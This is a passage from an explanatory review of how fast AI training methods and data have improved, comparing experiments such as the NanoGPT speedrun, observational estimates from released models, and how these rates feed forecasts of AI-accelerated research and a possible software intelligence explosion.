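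The speedrun has other weaknesses as evidence. METR points out that the record contains only ideas that worked, so nobody knows how many failed attempts came before each one. Thousands of small choices aimed at one model size and one test text may not help elsewhere. Gundlach found that contestants' methods gave similar gains when used to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, though the gains were slightly larger in the small model. Some changes clearly carry over, such as Muon, which was used in Kimi K2.

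### Data against model recipes

The speedrun and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues both keep the text source fixed, so neither can show how much better data has helped. Patel and Han measured this directly in an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a published model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimiser, starting weights and settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest text collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The latest is UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from a much larger web crawl.

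They trained models using combinations of the recipes and collections, with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best split between model size and number of training tokens at each compute budget. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
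|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Data only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both together | About 15 | 1.57 |

The 15 comes from compounding the yearly figure over six years. Patel and Han summarise the result as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models, which is the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. On a logarithmic scale the imbalance is smaller, and data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

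In the last row of the table, improving both gives a factor of 15, but it would give 44 if the gains multiplied. This shortfall of about threefold is similar to the one that Gundlach and colleagues found for parts of a transformer. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each text collection explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The two findings are compatible because test scores don't rise by the same amount every time compute doubles, so effects that add up in points need not multiply in compute.

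How datasets rank depends heavily on the test used. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, an earlier collection. The Pile contains scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, which probably help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. A test of programming or law might rank the collections differently. If a filter happens to select text that resembles the test, the data will look better than it is in general.

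Patel and Han think their result could change with scale. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and aggressive filtering may leave so little that developers have to repeat it many times. Many changes to models were valuable mainly because they made more compute usable, which runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP can't show, so Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. They tuned little besides the learning rate, and say that the true uncertainty about the recipes is wider than their error bars.

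Other evidence also suggests that data plays a large role, but estimates of the gain vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Jeffrey Li and others, who claimed that their new dataset made training ten times more efficient. Most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, at budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

Some of the apparent gain from better data may come from using data better. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, after training on under 10 billion tokens. OpenAI may have used about 100 billion, though it never published the number. But the original training run probably repeated its small dataset about ten times, while the reproduction used fresh text. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone, with the amount of text held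 equal, was worth a factor of 2 to 4 over this period. That is well below 12, and the difference could come from the test, the amount of text or the inclusion of more recent datasets.

### What each experiment holds fixed

The results are easier to reconcile when set beside what each experiment allowed to change.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Allowed to change | Result measured | Compute of the actual runs |
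|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Basic network design, image size | Loss, optimiser, activation, regularisation, number of images | Test error | About 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text source, tokeniser, text length | Architecture, optimiser, schedule | Compute to reach a given loss | Up to about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Text source, target loss, processors, active weights | Almost everything else | Seconds | Under 10¹⁹ FLOP |
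| Patel and Han | Tokeniser, text length, batch size, tests | Model recipe, text source | Compute to reach a given test score | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Three of these experiments give a yearly rate of improvement from changes to language models since 2019, with the text source held fixed. Patel and Han found a factor of 1.24 a year, and the speedrun gives 1.6. According to Gundlach, the methods in the LSTM study predict a gain of a factor of 2.85 between 2019 and 2023, or 1.3 a year. The two lower figures come from already published, general-purpose methods. Speedrun contestants also used unpublished ideas and tuned everything for one model size, and their contest ran into 2026. A rate of 1.2 to 1.3 therefore seems a reasonable estimate for published changes in small models, while the 1.6 shows how much further people can get by optimising for a single target.

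Adding better data raises Patel and Han's rate to 1.57. This is close to the speedrun's 1.6 only by coincidence, because the 1.57 includes six years of improvements in data and the speedrun's rate includes none.

All these training runs were small. Even 10¹⁹ FLOP is less than a thousandth of the compute Gundlach and colleagues assign to a notable model of 2023. If good data matters less and architecture matters more in larger models, the balance Patel and Han found could reverse in frontier models. They suggest repeating the experiment with more compute.

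## Estimates of how fast training methods improve

Retraining frontier models with the methods of five years ago would be far too expensive, so most estimates of a yearly rate rely on models that developers have released. Analysts collect each model's release date, training compute and test results, then calculate how much less compute later models needed for the same result. These estimates cover much larger models than the experiments do, but nobody controlled what changed from one model to the next. Most count everything except compute, including better data, as algorithmic progress.

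### Two ways to estimate a yearly rate

The simpler method is to choose a test score and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months is equivalent to a fall of 10^(12/7.5), or about 40-fold, per year.

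With so few models, this method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, points out that this rate of improvement compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

The other method is to fit a formula to all the models at once, with a term for the passage of time. In simplified form it is

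ln L = a − α ln C − γt

where L is the loss, C is training compute, t is the release date in years, and a is a constant. The number α says how much extra compute lowers the loss, and γ says how much a year of better methods lowers it. Multiplying compute by e^(γ/α) has the same effect as waiting a year, so e^(γ/α) is the yearly rate. If α = 0.05 and γ = 0.052, the rate is e^1.04, or 2.8.

People often express the rate as a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to fall by half. A halving time of 8 months means 12/8 = 1.5 halvings a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year.

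The fitted formula depends less on any single model, but fitting it requires separating the effect of compute from the effect of time, and the two have increased together. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and ln L falls by about 0.12 a year, several values of α are consistent with both trends.

| α | Yearly fall due to compute | Yearly fall due to methods (γ) | Implied rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
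| 0.07 | 0.099 | 0.024 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 2.8 |
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.080 | 14 |

If compute had grown by exactly the same factor every year, no amount of data could show which row was right. Developers release both small and large models every year, so real data can help, but the estimates remain uncertain. The formula also averages over different levels of performance and assumes a particular scaling law, which Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, thinks is unlikely to be exactly true.

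### From 1.7 to 60 times a year

The early estimates were for image classifiers. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained published networks to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the rate by fitting a formula. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that the compute needed halved every nine months, an improvement of 2.5 times a year, with an uncertainty interval of 4 to 25 months for the halving time. They attributed about 45% of the progress in image classification to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

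Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then applied the approach to language in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on standard collections of text, mainly Wikipedia articles and newspaper stories. They used Chinchilla's formula, with the effective numbers of weights and training tokens each growing exponentially over time. They tried around 90 versions, and their preferred one gave a halving time of about 8 months.

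The interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement each year. Over 11 years, these rates compound to factors of about 700 and 90 million. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data, and it now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, with the same central estimate.

Some of the 90 versions let the scaling exponents change over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. The data are therefore consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' later argument that some gains grow with compute. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress was speeding up or slowing down. They estimated that the transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary progress, according to MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where some of them worked. At 2.8 times a year, that is a factor of a little under 8, far below the several hundredfold gain that Gundlach and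 colleagues calculated for large models.

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test of what people now want from language models, but most harder tests are useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 tests. They gave each of 179 models a capability score S and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that

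test result = σ(slope × (S − D))

where σ is the sigmoid, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty gets 50%. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. They related capability to compute with

S = k ln C + b

where b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they looked at models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. This gave k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the rate was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

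This result depends on only 12 models, four from each of three Llama generations. The first generation alone gives an estimate of 5 times a year, Llama 2 alone gives 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives about 3, though some of the gain from better methods is probably included in the estimated effect of compute. A single regression on compute and date gives 20.

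Scher thought 12 models were too few and preferred to track the least compute needed to reach each level of capability. Capability was measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and the models came from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels was a fall in compute by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels put the factor at about 60. The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 a year.

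Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level falls. Progress at the frontier may differ, because developers there have no better model to learn from. Several features of the method also push the estimate up. It selects the model that used the least compute at each level, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is likely to set the trend. A few such errors led an early version to estimate an improvement of about 200 times a year, and Scher then corrected them.

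A critic suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, accounted for the rest of the result. Without them the average dropped to 44, but the median was still 16. The critic considered the method unreliable but expected a 13-fold fall over the following year, not far from Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted a formula with separate terms for compute, release period and developer to the results of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models date from October 2022 to March 2025. Over that window, progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the first and last release periods are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly a factor of 3.5 per year.

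Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft used compute 61 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently as they did. Even within the major companies, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, after allowing for release date.

Estimates from the least-compute method depend heavily on which models the analyst includes. In the same data, the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold if only models from major developers are counted, and almost 8,000-fold if models from small developers are included too.

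| Study | What it covers | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image classifiers | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 tests, models since 2023 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | Ten tests, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 |
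| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | 3.5 | Not given |

Scher's range goes with an overall judgement of 20 times a year, which also takes other people's estimates into account.

The rates mostly rise down the table, but that alone doesn't show that progress has accelerated. The later studies used tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, which developers deliberately train for, while the 2024 study used only text prediction. The highest figures also come from the method that selects the cheapest models.

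Newer results come mainly from experiments and are lower. For example, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives 1.6 times a year for the NanoGPT speedrun. As of September 2026, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, had no newer yearly estimate based on published models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study.

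### Differences between developers

The formula fitted in 2024 assumes that everyone who releases a model in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could bias the estimated rate badly in either direction.

If developers with better methods also use more compute, the fit gives compute some of the credit for their methods. It then overestimates α and underestimates the yearly rate. But a developer with better methods may not need as much compute to stay ahead of its rivals. If so, the models that use the least compute have the best methods, compute looks less useful than it is, and the rate comes out too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second, with a moderate correlation in each. (Whitfill warns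 that the exact figures depend on how much developers differ.)

Estimates can differ a lot depending on which models are compared. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on the HellaSwag test. This comparison alone would suggest that training methods became about ten times less efficient in two years.

Whitfill also made a rough estimate of the bias. The exponent for the amount of data was about 0.04 in the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed. Since the estimated rate of progress is γ divided by an exponent of this kind, progress may be nine times slower than they reported. If this correction applied to the whole rate, it would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 6 years, which is equivalent to progress of 12% a year.

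Much of that gap probably arises because the formula behind the 0.37 includes a constant, E, for the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, and Ho and colleagues left E out. With the corrected Chinchilla formula and unlimited weights, going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss from 2.27 to 2.01. A formula without E needs an exponent of only 0.05 to produce the same fall, so the two exponents would differ by a large factor even if every developer used identical methods. Ho and colleagues report that including E made little difference to their halving times.

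Whitfill's general point still holds, and Anson Ho has called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 estimate. Mertens and colleagues deal with part of the problem with a formula that gives each major developer its own level of efficiency. The formula can't account for a developer whose methods improve faster than everyone else's, or for the large differences between models from the same company.

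### Which improvements count

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes says he thinks the learning algorithm itself has improved much more slowly than these rates suggest. He puts the total improvement since 2018 at under tenfold, or about 30% a year, leaving aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for several smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2 for newer ones such as Muon, which multiply to at most 9. He first guessed a total of 3 to 5, but raised the estimate after readers objected. One of them listed techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested.

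As a check, Byrnes broke the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 into factors. These factors are guesses, but they show how much the yearly rate depends on what people count.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Yearly rate, counting this row and those above |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | 5 | 1.3 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.7 |
| Faster software on the same hardware | 2.5 | 1.9 |
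| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 2.5 |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods make training about four times as efficient each year. His company regularly finds such improvements, which he calls "compute multipliers". Most improve efficiency only about 1.2-fold, but a few improve it as much as tenfold. Byrnes objects that a fourfold gain each year would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years, which he finds impossible to believe.

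Amodei put the current rate of improvement at a factor of 4 per year, up from 1.68 in 2020. The 2020 figure matches Hernandez and Brown's result. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68 to 4 over the next five years, the total improvement would be about 120-fold. Byrnes doubts this reading, because a few tenfold improvements would together exceed that total.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its processors' theoretical speed. It buys more processors, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers restore it. They could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but it only returns the company to 60%, and the overall improvement comes from buying more compute. One of Byrnes's readers supported this with published figures for five training systems from 2019 to 2025, all between 30% and 55%. Improvements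 of this kind take a lot of work, but they can't multiply indefinitely, because nobody can use more than 100% of a processor.

Better data is probably the largest disputed category. In an essay that Byrnes cites, Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Alibaba's Qwen3 is very similar to Meta's Llama 2 in architecture and training set-up, yet it is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all close to what capability tests measure. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including example answers by doctors and scientists.

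Millidge suggested testing this by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data. Patel and Han ran an experiment of that kind, and its result supports Millidge's view, at least for small models.

One reply was that progress in data still counts as progress. This is fair when measuring how quickly models improve, but the distinction between data and algorithms matters when asking whether researchers are finding better algorithms. Progress in the two is also hard to separate. For example, practice problems with automatic checks became much more useful once developers had a good way to train on them with reinforcement learning.

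Data explains some high estimates better than others. In 2024 Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted a fixed set of ordinary texts, and carefully chosen exam-style data improves that much less than it improves exam scores. Gains that grow with compute are a more likely explanation for their estimate.

### Distillation and post-training

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training run, this is a gain of about 33-fold. But training DistilBERT required BERT, and training both takes 103% of the compute needed for BERT alone.

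The two figures serve different purposes. If the large model already exists, a newcomer can get most of its abilities with 3% of the compute, so distillation belongs in an estimate of catch-up progress, which is why Scher includes it. Distillation helps much less in building the most capable model yet, because there is no better model to learn from. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate in 2025, though adding them back lowered the rate only from 6× to 5× per year. Developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so both versions probably included some distilled models. Synthetic data causes the same problem when a larger model generated it.

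Post-training can also distort estimates of progress, because analysts usually know only how much compute was used for pretraining. Suppose a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. An analyst who counts only the pretraining will mistake the gains from the extra compute for better methods. Scher thinks that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most of the models in the study, with Grok 4 as an exception. The error will grow as developers do more reinforcement learning.

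Leaving out post-training would be a bigger problem if the aim is to measure capability. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, gave a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Measuring only text prediction would miss most of this gain. Anthropic has put the gain from post-training at threefold per year, but called the figure informal and gave no reasoning for it.

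Reasoning models also shift compute from training to use. Of Scher's two Qwen models, Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth as much compute to train as the other, but it cost more to run on the tests because it generated many more tokens at about the same cost per token. Comparing only training compute shows a large improvement but leaves out the higher cost of each answer.

Another concern is that developers train for the tests themselves. In 2025, Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' progress on tests whose results AI companies usually report with their progress on other tests. Models did better on the reported tests by about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could easily have been chance. Both groups contained many questions in mathematics, code and reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether models improved as much at work that is harder to measure.

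### The price of using a model

Prices are easier to observe than training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper that Gundlach led, reports that the price of reaching a given test result fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of this fall came from cheaper hardware and from competition, which reduces profit margins. To remove those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, and divided the fall in their prices by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year.

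Prices per token have fallen faster. OpenAI has put the fall at 40-fold a year for a fixed level of intelligence, and Scher found 37-fold or 82-fold, depending on the averaging method. These figures overstate the saving if newer models use more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls 40-fold but a model uses four times as many tokens, the answer is only 10 times cheaper.

The 3-fold figure is close to the 2.8-fold figure that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for training, but the two measure different things. A developer can train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to use, as Meta did with Llama 3, but this raises the training compute needed for a given result.

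Byrnes attributes most of the fall in prices to distillation. A reader objected that distillation should bring a single large saving, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that the large models keep improving, so a small model that learns from a newer large model can match a bigger model that learned from an older one. In that case, prices can keep falling as long as the large models improve, even if distillation methods stay the same.

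### Anson Ho's best guess

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, reviewed the evidence in February 2026. He called it "pretty shoddy" but still guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. His estimate covers all of training, including better data and post-training.

His main argument is that several methods with different weaknesses all give at least a few-fold improvement each year. He also compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which used about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU. From the relationship between compute and MMLU results in other GPT models, he calculates a 2- to 5-fold improvement each year.

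Ho acknowledges that a tenfold improvement each year is hard to reconcile with the history of the methods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs but came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a nearly millionfold improvement between them. He thinks better data and gains that grow with compute explain much of this, but is not sure they explain all of it. He also suggests that progress may have sped up recently because of post-training.

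The lower part of his range seems better supported, at least until early 2025. The gpt-oss comparison gives 2 to 5, Mertens and colleagues' result works out to about 3.5, and the higher estimates rely heavily on a few Llama models or on the cheapest model at each level. None of these figures measures improvements to the learning algorithm alone. For those, Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year is close to what small experiments have found.

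### Compared with other algorithms

Even the lower estimates are fast by the standards of computer science. In 2021, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied the history of 113 common computing problems. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results as showing minimal improvement for about half of the problems. Between 30% and 43% had improved at least as fast as hardware under Moore's law, about 1.4 times a year, and 14% had improved dramatically.

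Practical software for hard problems has often improved faster than hardware, though seldom as fast as the estimates for AI. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, 9 times as fast, a gain of about 1.1-fold a year. They made a harder version, in which some answers must be whole numbers, 50 times as fast, or about 1.2-fold a year. Progress was much faster between 1988 and 1995, when linear programming sped up more than 1,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year.

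The comparison is imperfect, because a linear program has a correct answer, and a better algorithm can only reach it sooner. For around half of the standard problems, researchers have also proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than the best known one. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for training a language model, and developers can change the data as well as the algorithm.

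## How the estimates enter forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters use the yearly rate of algorithmic improvement to estimate how much progress developers will make with the computers they can afford. They multiply training compute by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed older method. The product, called effective compute, is the amount of compute the older method would need to match the new model.

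### Multiplying compute by better methods

If training compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models, it will grow 69-fold in three years. If the compute needed for a given result also halves every eight months (an improvement of 2.83 times a year), better methods will contribute another factor of 23, and effective compute will grow about 1,560-fold. At the NanoGPT speedrun's rate of 1.6 times a year, methods would contribute a factor of only 4.1, and effective compute would grow about 280-fold.

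The slower forecast reaches 1,560 only eleven months after the faster one, because growth in compute accounts for most of the increase in both. After ten years, the slower forecast is about three years behind.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the growth of compute into cheaper hardware (1.5-fold a year) and larger investment (2.5-fold a year). Multiplying these by a factor of 3 for algorithms gives yearly growth in effective compute of 11.25-fold, which they round down to 10-fold. Ten years at that rate would raise effective compute 10-billion-fold. They call the figure conservative, but warn that the errors in the three factors also compound.

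Forecasters can safely multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency only if a method's efficiency gain doesn't depend on how much compute developers use. A transformer's gain over an LSTM can grow by 63% a year just because developers use more compute. A forecaster who mistook that growth for improvement in methods would predict a further 4.3-fold gain even if training compute stayed constant for three years, when there would be no further gain.

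Forecasters also risk counting the same gain twice. Effective compute measured against an LSTM is the compute an LSTM would need to match a model's performance. If a forecaster uses that figure to predict performance from a transformer's steeper scaling curve, the transformer's advantage is counted a second time.

Gundlach and colleagues name AI 2027, a scenario described below, among the forecasts that assume smooth algorithmic gains at any level of compute. The assumption causes little error while compute stays on trend, because the measured rate of progress already includes the effect of scale. It matters much more in a forecast where compute growth slows or software improves much faster than compute grows.

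### The rate in named forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the time, using comparisons such as the amount of computation in a human brain. Cotra then projected how much better methods would reduce that requirement each year and how much the available compute would grow. The median date at which the available compute would meet the requirement was around 2050.

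Cotra assumed that the computing requirement would halve about every two to three years. Over ten years, a halving time of 2.5 years gives a 16-fold improvement, while one of eight months gives about 33,000-fold. Anson Ho reports for Epoch AI that the blogger Scott Alexander later argued that underestimating this rate may have made the forecast more than a decade too late. Cotra had lowered the rate deliberately, partly because models can improve faster on published tests than on useful work. The assumed rate, about 1.3 times a year, is close to Steven Byrnes's estimate for the learning algorithm alone, but it was too low for all sources of improvement combined, including data and post-training.

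In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff", the rate of algorithmic progress is an output instead of an assumption. Growth in effective compute lets the model's AI do a larger share of all tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, and that research raises effective compute further.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, applies a multiplier to algorithmic progress. In the scenario, AI assistants make progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, and AI makes it 4 times as fast in 2027. A multiplier of 4 means that one year brings four years of ordinary progress, so its effect depends heavily on the ordinary rate. One year at that multiplier gives a 64-fold improvement if the ordinary rate is 2.83-fold a year, but less than sevenfold if it is 1.6-fold.

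Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now maintains a fuller model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the model sets the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", meaning AI that the leading company would keep for coding even if it had to fire its human software engineers. The model originally used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes successfully half the time. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, assuming that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. A speed-up of 1.2 would become 1.4, then 1.8, then 2.6.

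New evidence made the model out of date in November 2026. A small METR team had spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term marks the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without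 AI. The group's simple extrapolations put this between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is a strong claim. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and training compute still grows 4.1-fold a year, methods and data together would have to improve about 16-fold a year instead of 2.83-fold.

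The evidence for Anthropic's acceleration is thin. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound depends on how much progress each extra unit of research effort produces.

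### When AI does the research

The standard model comes from economics. It uses a number r for the returns to research, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling of efficiency lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the rate of research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months.

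| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 months | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down, because good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. If r is above 1, progress speeds up even without new computers, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. With r = 2, all the doubling times add up to only 27 months, so efficiency would mathematically become infinite, though in reality some limit would stop it first.

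When efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. The estimates of algorithmic progress matter most in this calculation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so r is 1. If effort still triples but efficiency improves only 1.6-fold a year, r is 0.43. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, r is 2.1.

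Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in 2025 that r was between 1 and 4. Other central estimates of r include 0.83 from the history of computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Eth and Davidson have also pointed out that a rate of 3 is conservative, and Ho agrees that a higher rate makes an explosion much more likely.

AI currently does only part of AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score on which doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. On this scale, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

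Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain. Compounded over 16 points, that is 9% per point, below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the benefit per point is rising.

Their conclusion depends on the assumed rate of 3. At Ho's rate of 10, the same formula requires only about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. At a rate of 1.6, it requires 36%.

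Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the standard model because it lets enough weak researchers replace a strong one. In Tadepalli's model, AI progresses by becoming able to do a larger share of research tasks and by getting more done per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only the share of tasks grows, the same computers have to cover more work.

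The estimated returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, the latter just above the threshold of 1. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that account for uncertainty in the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. This is mainly the rate for running models, though Tadepalli also uses estimates for training to help estimate it.

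### Training compute as a bottleneck

All these estimates of r attribute all past progress to research effort. If some of that progress came from using the same inventions with more compute, the estimates overstate the contribution of research, and an explosion on a fixed stock of computers is less likely.

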